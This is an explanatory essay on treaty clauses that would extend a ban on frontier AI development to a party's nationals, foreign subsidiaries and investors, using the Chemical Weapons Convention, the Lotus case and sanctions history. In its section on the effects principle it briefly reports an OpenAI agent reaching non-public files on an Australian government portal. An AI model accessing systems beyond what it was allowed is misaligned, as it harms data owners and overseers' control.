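# Treaty clauses that bind a party's nationals, subsidiaries and investors abroad

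## Why partial agreements try to follow people, companies and money abroad

An anti-circumvention clause is a provision in a treaty or statute that stops those bound by a ban from doing the banned thing through another place, company or person. The best-known example is in the Chemical Weapons Convention, which requires each member state to forbid its citizens to make or use chemical weapons anywhere in the world. States add such clauses because most agreements are partial, meaning that some states join (the parties) and others do not (the non-member states). If a ban applies only on the parties' territory, their citizens and companies can continue the banned activity in a non-member state.

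An agreement to limit frontier work would face the same difficulty. Frontier work is the development of the most capable AI models, which an agreement might define by the computing power used to develop them, their capabilities, or the techniques that produce them. If a group of states banned it at home, a laboratory could rebuild its research team in a state that had not joined, a cloud company could rent out its machines there, and investors could fund both. This movement of restricted activity to places without the restriction is usually called leakage.

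*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US non-profit that argues for a worldwide halt. It roughly estimates that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China stopped together without enforcing the halt elsewhere, the next closest developer would probably need a couple of years. These are advocates' estimates, and they include progress that developers outside the agreement might make with their own researchers, machines and money. Anti-circumvention clauses, which bind the parties' citizens and companies, would not affect that progress. They can only help where people, machines and money from inside the agreement would let an outside developer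 catch up sooner, so their value depends on how much outside developers need from the parties.

No binding international limit on frontier AI work exists. On 23 November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres was still asking states to "begin discussions" on a common framework, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). Four days earlier, President Trump had rejected "any form of globalist regulation", as Daily Sabah reported in *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form*. The evidence on whether such clauses work therefore comes from national law and from other fields, such as chemical weapons and seabed mining.

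### What people, companies and capital supply

Scher and colleagues write that AI progress depends on large numbers of specialised chips and on better algorithms, meaning the methods for training a model. Customs services can look for chips, but knowledge of unpublished methods is largely in researchers' heads and travels with them. This knowledge also weakens any limit based only on computation. Their draft treaty would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ floating-point operations (the basic arithmetic steps of a computer), but they note that the capability available from a given amount of computation rises quickly as algorithms and data improve. A developer in a non-member state could therefore gain a good deal by hiring a few people who know the newest methods, without buying more chips. How much is hard to say, because outsiders cannot see what the leading laboratories keep unpublished.

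Frontier training needs thousands of specialised chips, but a developer can rent them by the hour from a cloud company, often through a local subsidiary that runs the data centre. A company based in a country that has joined the agreement can therefore keep control of the chips while they train a model that belongs to someone outside the agreement. In mid-November 2026 the US Commerce Department tightened its rules on who may use some advanced chips and servers remotely, and China's foreign and commerce ministries both objected, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. A company can also move its own frontier research into a foreign subsidiary.

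AI development also needs capital. Scher and colleagues put the price of sixteen H100s, a common Nvidia data-centre chip, at about $500,000 in 2025. At that price, ten thousand would cost a little over $310 million, excluding buildings, electricity and salaries. The National's *AI needs more than market forces to keep it safe* (2026) reports that Anthropic, the US developer of the Claude models, was preparing in November 2026 to list its shares at a valuation between $1.3 trillion and $1.45 trillion. A listed developer can raise money from pension funds and ordinary savers in many countries, most of whom will never have a say in what it builds. If the developer is in a non-member state, savers in member states may finance work that their own governments have banned at home.

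People and money are partly interchangeable for a foreign developer, which can use investment to hire researchers and rent chips. If a treaty bans members' nationals from working abroad but leaves investment alone, the developer has a reason to raise its salaries and recruit elsewhere. A ban on investment alone is also weak, because a rich non-member state can replace the money and the developer can still hire members' nationals, whom the state may not be able to replace.

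### On what grounds a state may make rules for conduct abroad

A state's jurisdiction is its lawful power to make rules, try cases and enforce the results. Oxman (2007), in the encyclopedia entry *Jurisdiction of States*, holds that under any theory of jurisdiction, a state must be able to show a sufficient link between itself and whatever it wants to regulate. Four kinds of link matter for frontier work.

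Territorial jurisdiction is a state's right to make rules for everyone and everything on its territory. States invoke it more often than any other ground for jurisdiction, and it can apply even when only part of an offence happens inside the border. Oxman gives the example of a fraud by post or electronic message, where the state where the fraudster is and the state where the victims are may both claim jurisdiction. By the same reasoning, a researcher who directs a training run abroad by remote login from her home country does part of the work there, so a territorial ban could cover her unless she left.

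Nationality jurisdiction is a state's right to make rules for its nationals wherever they are. Several states can try their citizens at home for offences committed abroad, and tax law often applies to citizens living in other countries. Each state decides who its nationals are, but other states have to accept the claim only if there is a genuine link between the person and the state.

A rule based on nationality also requires someone to check people's nationality. In June 2026 a US government directive required Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models. The company could not verify its users' nationality in real time and switched both models off for everyone for 18 days, according to Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?*. An employer knows far more about its staff than a company knows about its website's users, so a ban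 on nationals taking certain jobs should be easier to administer than that directive.

Companies have nationality too, since the law treats a company as a legal person with rights and duties separate from those of the people behind it, but states disagree on how to determine that nationality. According to Oxman, many common-law countries look to the place of incorporation and many civil-law countries to the place where the company has its seat, while for some purposes a state may look to whoever controls the company. The International Court of Justice gave the control test little support in the *Barcelona Traction* case, when it refused to hear Belgium's claim over a Canadian company that did business in Spain, although most of the shareholders were Belgian. The case shows that a company does not automatically take its owners' nationality. It does not settle what a state may demand of its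 companies' foreign subsidiaries, because it concerned a state's right to bring a claim on a company's behalf rather than its right to regulate the company.

The effects principle lets a state apply its law to acts abroad that cause injury at home. In September 2026 Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, confirmed that an agent belonging to OpenAI, the US developer of ChatGPT, had reached non-public files on the country's Medicare statistics portal, though Biometric Update reports that a government review found no access to sensitive personal data. Australia could plausibly use the principle to apply its own law to such an intrusion wherever the operator was. A ban on frontier work is harder to justify this way because it aims to stop development before any harm occurs. States also disagree about how far the principle extends to economic effects, since business in one country has effects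 in many.

The protective principle lets a state act against foreigners abroad who attack its governmental functions, for instance by counterfeiting its currency, lying to its officials or assaulting its diplomats. A government could argue that an uncontrolled superintelligence would threaten those functions more than counterfeiting does. That argument would go well beyond the accepted examples, and Oxman notes that states seldom invoke the principle explicitly, even when they extend their laws to terrorists.

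Nationality is therefore the natural legal basis for a clause that follows a party's own people and companies abroad. The effects and protective principles would let a party regulate foreigners as well, but this would cause a dispute with the foreigners' government. Rules that apply abroad were once unusual. In *Extraterritorial jurisdiction* (2014), the International Law Commission, the UN body that works on codifying international law, attributed their spread partly to the growing movement of people across borders and the growing number of multinational companies.

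### The Lotus judgment: making a rule and enforcing it

A state may be allowed to make a rule for someone abroad and still have no power to enforce it there. Lawyers usually start, on both points, from a 1927 judgment of the Permanent Court of International Justice, the forerunner of the International Court of Justice.

Just before midnight on 2 August 1926, the French mail steamer *Lotus* collided on the high seas with the Turkish collier *Boz-Kourt* and cut it in two. Eight Turkish nationals died. The *Lotus* picked up ten survivors and went on to Constantinople. The Turkish authorities there asked the French officer of the watch, Lieutenant Demons, to give evidence, and then arrested him. A criminal court sentenced him to eighty days in prison and a fine of twenty-two pounds, and gave the Turkish captain a slightly heavier penalty. France protested, and the two governments agreed to ask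 the international court whether international law allowed Turkey to prosecute Demons.

France argued that Turkey needed a rule of international law giving it jurisdiction over a Frenchman's conduct on a French ship. Turkey answered that it was free to prosecute unless a rule forbade it. The court agreed with Turkey, holding that international law leaves states "a wide measure of discretion" to apply their laws and their courts' jurisdiction to people and acts abroad. The deaths had occurred on a Turkish ship, which the court treated like Turkish territory, and it found no rule that prevented Turkey from regarding the offence as committed there.

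The court treated enforcement the opposite way. Unless a rule permits it, a state "may not exercise its power in any form in the territory of another State". The court gave the example of a warship that comes upon a collision and sends an officer aboard the foreign vessel to investigate or take evidence, which would in itself break international law. Enforcement jurisdiction, the power to arrest, search, seize or try, therefore stops at the border unless the other state consents. Turkey could hold Demons because his ship put into a Turkish port and he went ashore. Inspectors from a party to an AI agreement would be in the same position as that naval officer if they arrived uninvited at a data centre in a non-member state.

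Lawyers have doubts about the permissive half of the judgment. Oxman calls it unclear whether states are free to act wherever no rule forbids it, and notes that later treaties on the law of the sea did not adopt the court's result for collisions. He suggests this may be partly because the court never discussed defendants who could not have known their conduct would cause harm in that particular state. These doubts matter little when a state regulates its own citizens, because even the stricter theory, which the Permanent Court of International Justice set out for the sake of argument, listed jurisdiction over nationals among the accepted exceptions to the territorial character of criminal law. They matter more when a state tries to regulate a company that formally belongs to another country. Merely passing a law can bring a diplomatic protest, because it carries the threat of enforcement.

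### A developer in state N

Suppose state A has joined an agreement and state N has not. A's law bans frontier work on A's territory. A developer in N is training a model well above the agreed limit, and it has three ties to A. Its chief scientist is a citizen of A who has moved to N. It rents its computing from a company in N that is a wholly owned subsidiary of a cloud company in A. A pension fund in A also owns part of it indirectly. The pension fund is a limited partner (an investor that supplies money but doesn't choose the investments) in an offshore fund, which holds shares in the developer through a second offshore fund.

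A's ban does not apply to any of them. The scientist works in N. The subsidiary's machines are in N, and under the incorporation test the company is a national of N. The pension fund is within A's territorial jurisdiction, since its offices, managers and bank accounts are all in A. But the ban covers frontier work, and the fund does none because it only buys a stake in another fund.

So A would have to extend its law in a different way for each tie. For the scientist, it needs a rule based on nationality, which international law clearly allows. For the pension fund, it would only have to ban facilitation at home, meaning helping, approving or financing a foreigner's act that A would punish if one of its own nationals did it. The subsidiary is harder. A could claim authority over it as a controlled foreign entity, a foreign company that a person or company of A controls, but N would probably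 object. A could instead order the parent, at home, not to let its subsidiaries rent computing for frontier work.

The grouping changes again when they are sorted by how easily A can enforce its rules against them. A can fine the parent company and the pension fund without leaving its own territory, though the fund's managers and A's regulators may not know what it holds through two layers of other funds. A can pass any law it likes against the scientist, but unless N hands her over, it must wait for her to come within reach, as Turkey did with Demons. The developer itself, whose founders and most of whose staff are from N, is outside A's nationality rules. Those rules can only deprive it of a scientist, a landlord and a shareholder, and whether that slows it down depends on how easily N can supply replacements.

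## The Chemical Weapons Convention's duty to punish nationals abroad

Treaties bind states, so Article VII of the Chemical Weapons Convention obliges each of the 193 member states to apply the treaty's bans to private people through national law. The article's first paragraph, which the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site of the State and Commerce Departments reproduces, has three parts. They cover (a) a state's territory, (b) other places under its control, and (c) its nationals wherever they are. All three refer back to the bans on states instead of listing separate crimes, so a government must stop private people from doing anything the convention forbids states to do.

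### Territory and places under control

Limb (a) requires a state to prohibit "natural and legal persons", meaning people and companies, from any banned activity on its territory or in any other place under its jurisdiction. The prohibition must include criminal penalties. It applies regardless of nationality, so a foreign chemist with a laboratory in Norway falls under Norwegian law just as a Norwegian one does.

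Gestri's *Jurisdiction over Private Extra-Territorial Activities under the Projected Chemical Weapons Convention* (1991), written for a workshop in Rome, examined the draft text while governments were still negotiating it. He took "any other place" to include the state's private ships and aircraft as well as its territorial sea. Foreign merchant ships have a right of innocent passage through the territorial sea, and he left open whether a coastal state could stop one that was carrying chemicals to a weapons programme in a third country.

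Under limb (b), a state must not permit the banned activities in any place under its control. The draft did not define control. Gestri thought it covered places that a state holds in fact without sovereignty over them, such as occupied territory or a military base abroad, and he found similar wording in the 1963 treaty against nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. For frontier work, the equivalent would be a data centre that a party's armed forces ran on a base in a non-member state.

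Limbs (a) and (b) apply only to particular places, so neither covers help given in a country that has not joined the convention. Gestri worried that a state seeking chemical weapons might stay out and get help from people and companies of the states that had joined. Limb (c) addresses this risk for people by obliging each state to extend the criminal law it has passed under limb (a) to banned activities "undertaken anywhere by natural persons, possessing its nationality, in conformity with international law".

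### What the negotiators disputed

The 1990 draft did not require states to punish their nationals for acts abroad. According to Gestri, a working paper from the negotiations recorded that delegations generally accepted jurisdiction over everyone on a state's own territory. They disagreed about how far they were "able and/or willing" to punish their nationals, whether people or companies, for acts abroad. The 1991 draft added limb (c), which covered only people.

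The reluctance arose because the negotiators were deciding whether every member would have to regulate conduct abroad. Most disputes about extraterritorial law start when one state wants to do this and others object. Several governments had spent decades opposing American attempts to apply competition law and trade embargoes to companies in their countries, and Gestri expected them to find it hard to write a broad version of the same practice into a treaty.

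Gestri also considered which legal ground could support the duty. The protective principle had too little acceptance beyond a few typical cases. Passive personality, under which a state claims jurisdiction because the victim is its national, was open to abuse and would not have served as a general basis. Universal jurisdiction lets any state punish certain crimes, such as piracy or the slave trade, regardless of who commits them or where. Gestri thought it unrealistic because in 1991 customary international law did not forbid a private person to develop or produce chemical weapons. He thought states could generally agree only on nationality. An agreement on frontier AI work would start from much the same position, since training a large model breaks no rule of customary law in a state that has not joined.

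The closing words of limb (c), "in conformity with international law", leave the limits of the duty to general international law. One limit, which Gestri takes from the British international lawyer Ian Brownlie, is that a state should not force its nationals abroad to break the law of the country where they live. A state may therefore punish a citizen for making a nerve agent if local law merely allows the work, but it is less clear whether it may do so if local law requires it.

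### Assisting, encouraging or inducing

The convention bans the making, stockpiling and use of chemical weapons. Article I(1)(d) also forbids a state to assist, encourage or induce anyone to do these things, and Article VII extends all these bans to private people.

This widens the offence in two ways. It covers people who never handle a chemical, such as a consultant who corrects a foreign programme's production process or an agent who recruits for it. It also applies whoever receives the help, so the helper commits an offence at home even if the recipient is a person or government from a state outside the convention and has broken no law.

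The ban on assisting also covers a company that helps a weapons plant in a non-member state from its head office. Limb (a) applies because the company gives that help on its home state's territory, even though the plant is abroad. In an AI agreement, the equivalent would be a ban on facilitation at home.

It is less clear how remote help can be before it stops counting as assistance. Selling a reactor vessel to a known weapons plant is assistance on any reading, while holding a few shares in the company that sold it probably is not. The convention leaves the cases in between to each state's own rules on complicity, which differ. States can also use these rules on their own. A Dutch court, for example, convicted Frans van Anraat of complicity in war crimes for knowingly supplying Iraq with chemicals for its weapons in the 1980s.

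### Who falls outside limb (c)

Companies are the most obvious omission. Limb (a) covers them only in places under a state's jurisdiction, and limb (c) does not cover them at all. Gestri pointed out that a company could therefore evade the convention by working in a third country, and he thought this was a real possibility. Firms controlled by Western nationals and based in developing countries, particularly India, had reportedly sold large quantities of material for chemical weapons to Iraq and other Middle Eastern states.

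He proposed that each state should also have to prohibit every company incorporated under its laws from carrying out banned activities anywhere. This duty would cover a foreign branch, which is legally the same person as the company at home, and he expected no special objections to it. He thought subsidiaries incorporated abroad would be much harder to cover, because the incorporation test makes them foreign. The final text of Article VII contains neither rule. A state may still go further than limb (c), which sets a minimum.

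The omission protects companies more than it protects the people who run them. If the directors of a foreign plant are citizens of a member state, a prosecutor could charge them personally under limb (c), but could not use it to fine or close the company. If the owners replace them with citizens of a non-member state, limb (c) would not cover the new directors either.

Foreign residents are a second gap. Someone who has lived and trained in a member state for twenty years without taking its citizenship must obey its chemical weapons law while there. Once that person moves to a non-member state, limb (c) does not require the member state to apply its law to them. This gap would affect laboratories that recruit internationally more than most employers. If two colleagues with the same knowledge left an AI company in a member state for the same job abroad, one might commit a crime and the other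 not, depending on their nationality.

In 1996 the Harvard Sussex Program, a research group on chemical and biological weapons based at the two universities, began work on a treaty to deal with foreigners who never lived in a member state but later entered one. Its *Commentary to the Draft Convention*, written around 2008, says that neither the chemical nor the biological weapons convention requires a state to have jurisdiction over foreigners on its territory who have used these weapons elsewhere. Neither convention provides for extradition.

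The Harvard Sussex draft would make it an international crime for any person to develop, produce, acquire, stockpile, transfer or use biological or chemical weapons, or to help or order others to do so. Each party would have to establish jurisdiction on four grounds: territory, nationality, the protection of its own security, and the nationality of the victims. For use of the weapons, a party would also need jurisdiction over anyone found on its territory, whatever their nationality and wherever the attack took place. The *Commentary* gives the example of a person in a third country who knowingly sells material or expertise to a state that is arming itself against a neighbour. The neighbour could ask any party where the seller was found to hand that person over. The party holding the suspect would have some discretion, since it would act only if satisfied that the circumstances warranted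 it.

The draft would also apply to officials who act under orders. Article VII depends on a government being willing to prosecute, so it is little use when the government itself is the offender. Syria, for example, is a member of the convention, but the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which administers it, lists four investigation reports since 2020 that identified the Syrian armed forces as having used chemical weapons (OPCW, 2026).

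Governments showed some interest in the proposal. The Netherlands presented it to an EU working group in January 2002, and the delegations agreed to pass it on to their governments. It was still a draft when the programme wrote its commentary about six years later. Its most important feature for an agreement on frontier work is that it treats making a weapon differently from using one. Every party has jurisdiction over any offender it finds, but only for use. An AI agreement would be trying to stop development, and for development even this ambitious draft requires some link between the prosecuting state and the offender, the place or the victims.

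### From treaty text to criminal charge

A prosecutor generally cannot charge anyone under Article VII itself, because it is addressed to governments. The OPCW monitors the steps in between through a list of "initial measures", the minimum that every member needs even if it has no chemical weapons and no chemical plants that it must declare. Four of them build the offence:

1. The law defines a chemical weapon, in terms that match the convention's.
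2. It prohibits people and companies from the activities that the convention bans.
3. It attaches criminal penalties.
4. It extends those penalties to the state's own citizens anywhere in the world.

A state can take the fourth step in very few words. Australia did so for biological weapons in a section of a 1976 statute that covers acts "done or omitted to be done by Australian citizens outside Australia". Each state chooses its own penalties, which can differ by type of weapon even within one country. According to the *Commentary*, New Zealand law allowed life imprisonment for chemical weapons offences but a maximum of ten years for using biological weapons.

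Without the fourth step, a state's chemical weapons offence covers only acts committed on its own territory. The country table in the OPCW's *Status of Implementation of Article VII of the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2024) lists Bahrain, Ecuador and Honduras as having every initial measure in place except this one. On that record, a Honduran who made a chemical weapon in Honduras would break the country's chemical weapons law, but one who did so in a non-member state would not.

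At the end of July 2024, 149 states reported full penalties for chemical weapons offences, and 131 reported that these penalties applied in full to their nationals abroad. At least 18 states therefore punished the conduct at home but did not fully extend the penalties to their nationals abroad. The table below adds the figures from the OPCW's *Overview of the Status of Implementation of Article VII* (2025) and its March 2026 note on counter-terrorism.

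| | Law covers all initial measures | Law covers some | No law reported | Penal law extends to nationals abroad, in full | In part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 107 | 35 | 47 | 122 | not available |
| July 2024 | 128 | 36 | 29 | 131 | 7 |
| July 2025 | 130 | 36 | 27 | 132 | 9 |
| March 2026 | 131 | 36 | 26 | not given | not given |

The series starts in 2013 because the members agreed on new criteria that year, having judged the old ones obsolete and ineffective. Between 2013 and 2025, the number of states with a full definition of chemical weapons in their law rose from 123 to 148, while the number that fully extend their law to nationals abroad rose only from 122 to 132. The second increase may be understated, because the OPCW has no separate count of partial extensions for 2013 and the 122 may include some.

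The figures come from the states themselves. In 2025, 136 of the 193 members answered the OPCW's request for an update, and the OPCW generally left the status of the others unchanged. Some governments reported less complete laws than they had reported in earlier years, which the OPCW partly attributes to poor record-keeping in national administrations. The figures show how many governments claim to have the law, which is probably the upper limit on how many could use it. They do not measure whether anyone investigates or prosecutes.

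Nearly 29 years after the convention took effect in April 1997, 62 members still lacked complete legislation. Refusal doesn't seem to be the main reason, since 25 of the 27 states without a law in July 2025 had told the OPCW that they had a draft, though some drafts had been stuck for years. Governments complained of too few staff, high turnover and a lack of expertise. An AI agreement that began with a small group of rich states would have fewer of these problems, but it would also have less time. If a party took five years to pass its law, its researchers could move abroad legally in the meantime.

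Because some members have not finished their laws, limb (c), the nationality limb, is needed for conduct in member states as well as in countries that never joined. The Convention has 193 members, so limb (a) applies to nearly every country's territory, but for a private person, a member without a law is not very different from a non-member. A citizen of a state with complete legislation who made chemical weapons in such a member could escape punishment there but would still be liable at home.

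### Other weapons agreements

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 is vaguer. Article IV, as quoted by CBW Events, a website that follows meetings on these treaties, requires each state to "take any necessary measures to prohibit and prevent" the development, production and possession of the weapons. It does not mention criminal law, and according to the *Commentary* only the chemical convention explicitly requires penal legislation and its extension to nationals abroad. Members of the biological convention have tried to make up for this without amending it. Their third review conference urged states to consider covering their nationals wherever the offence took place, and the sixth, in 2006, repeated the call, which states remain free to ignore. Australia's law shows that a willing government can cover its nationals abroad under the older wording, but that wording gives other states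 little reason to do so.

The *Commentary* also reads Article 9 of the convention against anti-personnel mines as imposing a duty similar to limb (c).

UN Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted in April 2004, differs from all of these in binding every member of the United Nations. Each state must adopt and enforce laws that prohibit any non-state actor from making, acquiring, transferring or using nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and from assisting or financing such acts. Unlike the chemical convention, the resolution leaves no non-member states to which the activity could move. It also mentions financing explicitly, whereas Article I(1)(d) of the convention has only the general word "assist".

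The resolution is weaker on jurisdiction. The *Commentary* notes that it does not specify when a state must apply its law to acts abroad, so a government could comply by banning only acts on its own territory. The resolution also has no rules on extradition or legal assistance, and it does not apply to people acting for a state. For frontier AI work, it is a model for binding states that would not join a treaty. Using it would require the Security Council to treat uncontrolled AI development in the same way, and the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France can each veto that.

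### The chief scientist under a copy of limb (c)

Suppose state A joins an agreement that copies Article VII and bans training runs above a fixed amount of computation. One of A's citizens has moved to state N and directs such a run for a developer there. A's ratification would not make her an offender, because the clause binds the state. A would have to pass a law that defines and prohibits such training, sets a penalty and extends it to citizens abroad. She normally could not be prosecuted for work she finished before that law took effect, since criminal law is not usually retroactive.

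Once the law was in force, the first argument at a trial might be over what the accused citizen of A had done. Her employer rents the chips and owns the model, so she could say that the company trained it and she was only an employee. A ban on assisting would defeat that defence, but it would also cover more junior citizens of A in the same laboratory, such as the engineer who keeps the chips running and perhaps the office manager. Cleaners and drivers at a chemical weapons plant raise the same question of who counts as assisting. At a large AI company the question would arise for many more people, most of whom do work that is ordinary elsewhere, so the drafters would do better to specify in the text which jobs count.

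She might then argue that the prosecution did not conform with international law. If N only permits her work, the argument is weak, because she can obey both countries by resigning. The argument is stronger if N makes it an offence for key AI staff to resign, because A would then be punishing her for work that the country where she lives compels. N would have a motive to pass such a law.

Her deputy is a citizen of N who spent ten years at a laboratory in A and knows the same methods. He commits no offence under limb (c). If he had passed secrets to N or started the project while still in A, limb (a) might apply to that earlier conduct, but not to his current job. A rule modelled on the Harvard Sussex draft would change this only if A could show that the project threatened its security or had harmed its citizens.

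The managers of the cloud subsidiary in N, by contrast, may be covered. Limb (c) does not apply to the subsidiary itself, because it is a legal person, but any manager who is a citizen of A and knowingly rents out the machines for the run is assisting the run. If the parent's executives approve the contract from their offices in A, limb (a) covers both them and the parent. Whether the pension fund is covered depends on whether "assist" includes supplying money through two other funds. Drafters who wanted to include this could borrow Resolution 1540's explicit reference to financing.

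The Chemical Weapons Convention does not oblige N to hand anyone over, because Article VII(2) requires only parties to give each other legal assistance in carrying out these duties. If the chief scientist travelled to another party, A could ask that state to extradite her.

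## Parent companies and their foreign subsidiaries

The cloud company in state A could run its data centre in N as a branch or as a subsidiary. A branch is legally part of the company in A, so A's rules for its own companies apply. A subsidiary has its own directors, contracts and debts, and the incorporation test makes it a national of N even if the parent in A owns every share.

The leading authority for the incorporation test is the International Court of Justice's judgment in *Barcelona Traction, Light and Power Company, Limited* (1970). Under the court's traditional rule, the right to protect a company diplomatically belongs to the state under whose law it is incorporated and where it has its registered office. The court rejected Belgium's claim even though Belgium said its nationals held 88% of the shares.

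In the same judgment, the court accepted that international law could, in exceptional cases, "lift the corporate veil", meaning disregard a company's separate existence. National courts sometimes do this, for example to prevent "the evasion of legal requirements". A could cite this if the cloud company set up its subsidiary in N to escape the ban. It would help A much less against a subsidiary that had been renting out machines in N for years before the agreement existed.

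### Banning the subsidiary directly

The simplest technique is to include foreign subsidiaries in the ban. According to Perlow's *Taking Peacetime Trade Sanctions to the Limit* (1983), a US Treasury circular of March 1942 covered any corporation "owned or controlled" by Americans, wherever it was organised or did business. In 1982 similar wording governed trade with North Korea, Cambodia and Vietnam.

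The US government did not always go this far. Its sanctions on Rhodesia, then under white minority rule, did not cover American subsidiaries in other countries. Its 1963 Cuba rules let foreign affiliates of American companies trade with Cuba if they used no American goods and no US citizens or residents took part.

A direct ban is weak because the subsidiary's own country can order the opposite, as France did in the 1960s, and has local police and courts to enforce its order. According to Quimbee's summary of the 1965 French appeal judgment in *Fruehauf Corp. v. Massardy*, the French company Berliet ordered a large number of trailers from Fruehauf-France to export to China. Fruehauf-France was a French company, but shareholders linked to Fruehauf Corporation of Detroit owned most of it. The US authorities began to investigate the sale as a possible breach of their embargo on China.

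The French directors of Fruehauf-France wanted to fulfil the contract with Berliet and took the American directors to court. Berliet bought about 40% of the company's exports, and cancelling could have cost more than five million francs in damages and put 600 jobs at risk. The French courts appointed a temporary administrator to run the company and carry out the contract.

A parent controls a subsidiary by voting its shares and choosing the directors, and it has those powers only because the host state's company law grants them. The French courts suspended the powers and did not need to dispute what American law required of Americans. A parent that loses control this way can truthfully tell its own government so, which may suit the parent if the contract was profitable.

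### The Soviet pipeline sanctions

The largest conflict over a direct ban began after Poland's government imposed martial law in December 1981. President Reagan held the Soviet Union partly responsible and banned exports of American oil and gas equipment to it. His main target was a 3,500-mile pipeline that was to carry Siberian gas to Western Europe. European manufacturers were building the turbines for its pumping stations with rotors from the American company General Electric. They already had some of the rotors, and a French company held a licence to make more.

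On 18 June 1982 Reagan extended the ban to goods that foreign subsidiaries of American companies made abroad, and to equipment that foreign companies made under American licences. The extended ban applied even to contracts these companies had signed before the sanctions began. The US Commerce Department estimated that the extension affected seven subsidiaries and about thirteen licensees.

Dresser-France, which made compressors, had the earliest delivery date. Dresser Industries of Dallas owned it through a company in Liechtenstein. The US government sent its instructions through the parent, and on 23 August the French government responded with a formal requisition order requiring Dresser-France to complete the contract. Three days later French police supervised the loading of the compressors onto a ship bound for the Soviet Union. That afternoon the Commerce Department barred Dresser-France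 from every transaction involving American goods or technical data, a penalty it later narrowed to oil and gas equipment.

The United States could not stop the ship, but it could refuse to supply the subsidiary. Malcolm Baldrige, the commerce secretary, estimated that such orders would cost Dresser-France and three other European companies between $75 million and $600 million each in lost sales over three years. American companies would lose about $600 million.

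Reagan lifted the sanctions in November 1982 and announced a "substantial agreement" with the Europeans on credit and gas purchases. Within hours the French foreign ministry declared that France was not a party to it. Perlow also reports that the Soviet Union was said to be developing its own rotor production. George Ball, a senior State Department official in the Kennedy years, recalled the Soviet ambassador thanking him for an earlier American embargo meant to block a pipeline, because it had forced the Soviet Union to build its own pipe factories.

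France overrode American instructions to a French subsidiary in both the Fruehauf and Dresser cases. *The pipeline quagmire*, a 1982 commentary in the Christian Science Monitor, called the response in the two cases "precisely the same". In August 1982 the European Communities protested that the American measures infringed the principle of territoriality, and that the link between a parent and a subsidiary did not let the United States treat companies incorporated in Europe as its nationals (*EC Comments*, republished 2023).

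A Dutch court reached much the same conclusion in a contract dispute. According to Quimbee's *Compagnie Europeenne des Petroles S.A. v. Sensor Nederland B.V*, a French company had bought 2,400 strings of geophones from Sensor, a Dutch company, for delivery to the Soviet Union. Geophones detect ground vibrations and are useful in the search for oil and gas. Sensor refused to deliver because its parent was American and it considered itself bound by the June embargo.

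The buyer sued in The Hague. In *Compagnie Européenne des Pétroles SA v. Sensor Nederland BV* (1982), the court examined whether the nationality principle, the protective principle or the effects doctrine could justify applying the embargo to a Dutch company. It found none of them sufficient and ordered Sensor to deliver. The buyer's lawsuit made it unnecessary for the Dutch government to issue a requisition order.

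### Putting the duty on the parent

A regulating state can avoid claiming authority over the subsidiary by placing the duty on the parent instead. The United States does this in its outbound investment rules, which restrict American money going into certain sensitive technologies, including some AI, in countries that it regards as a threat. As of May 2025, section 850.302 of those rules, U.S. Treasury's *Actions of a controlled foreign entity*, requires American people and companies to take "all reasonable steps" to stop the foreign companies they control from making deals that the rules would forbid the Americans to make themselves.

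If the subsidiary goes ahead anyway, the Treasury considers what the parent did to prevent it. The factors include compliance agreements between the two companies and, as Squire Patton Boggs' *US Outbound Investment Regulations* explains, whether the parent had shareholder rights and used them. A separate section, the U.S. Treasury's *Notification of actions of a controlled foreign entity* (2024), requires the parent to report any subsidiary transaction that it would have had to report as its own. The government can therefore learn about business abroad from a company under its jurisdiction, without sending an inspector.

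The duty extends from a parent to its subsidiaries but not from a subsidiary to its parent. The law firm Robinson Cole notes that an American company's foreign branches count as American under the rules, while its foreign-incorporated subsidiaries are covered only through the parent's duty. Foley Hoag, another law firm, says that a foreign company doesn't become American by having a subsidiary in the United States. If A copied this rule, a cloud group with its parent in N and a subsidiary in A would have no duty to A regarding its data centres in N.

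The larger weakness is that a parent complies by taking all reasonable steps, even if the forbidden transaction goes through. A parent can also avoid the duty by reducing its stake until the subsidiary no longer counts as controlled, though it then gives up some profit and influence.

The European Union's version is looser. In June 2024 it added Article 8a to Regulation 833/2014, its main set of trade sanctions on Russia. The article, quoted in K&L Gates' *Article 8a Best Efforts Explained* (2025), requires EU companies and individuals to "undertake their best efforts to ensure" that non-EU companies they own or control do not take part in activities that "undermine" the sanctions. The EU made a similar rule for Belarus. According to Mayer Brown's *EU Commission Adopts Guidance Clarifying ‘Best Efforts’ Obligations under EU Sanctions* (2024), the purpose was to make circumvention harder by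 "keeping in check" foreign subsidiaries.

The American test, whether the parent could have made the transaction itself, is fairly definite. "Undermine" is less definite, and the European Commission has issued two rounds of guidance on Article 8a. The first, in November 2024, treated best efforts as reasonable and proportionate steps, as Squire Patton Boggs' *Key Updates on the “Best Efforts” Obligation Under Article 8a* explains. Hughes Hubbard's *European Commission Releases FAQs on the “Best Effort” Obligation under EU Sanctions* (2024) adds that a parent can be liable if it knows that a subsidiary's activities undermine the sanctions and lets them continue. A clause in the regulation excuses some breaches, but a parent can rely on it only by showing that it made appropriate checks. The second round came in August 2025, and Baker McKenzie's *EU Commission Issues New Guidance on Best Efforts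 Obligations* (2025) still describes Article 8a as raising complex questions about how far EU sanctions apply to companies outside the EU.

The European Community rejected the parent-subsidiary link as a basis for American jurisdiction in 1982, so Article 8a looks like a reversal. Its defenders can answer that the article imposes duties only on EU companies and individuals. That may make little difference to the subsidiary, which receives the instruction either way. Dresser-France also received its instructions through its parent, and the French government still requisitioned its goods. A duty on the parent gives A a better legal argument, but N still has a reason to resist.

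### Banning help from the parent's staff

A state can also leave the subsidiary free to trade but forbid its own people to take part. Under the American sanctions on Rhodesia, subsidiaries outside Rhodesia could do business there, but US citizens, residents and anyone physically in the United States could not take part in those transactions. The 1963 Cuba rules had a similar condition.

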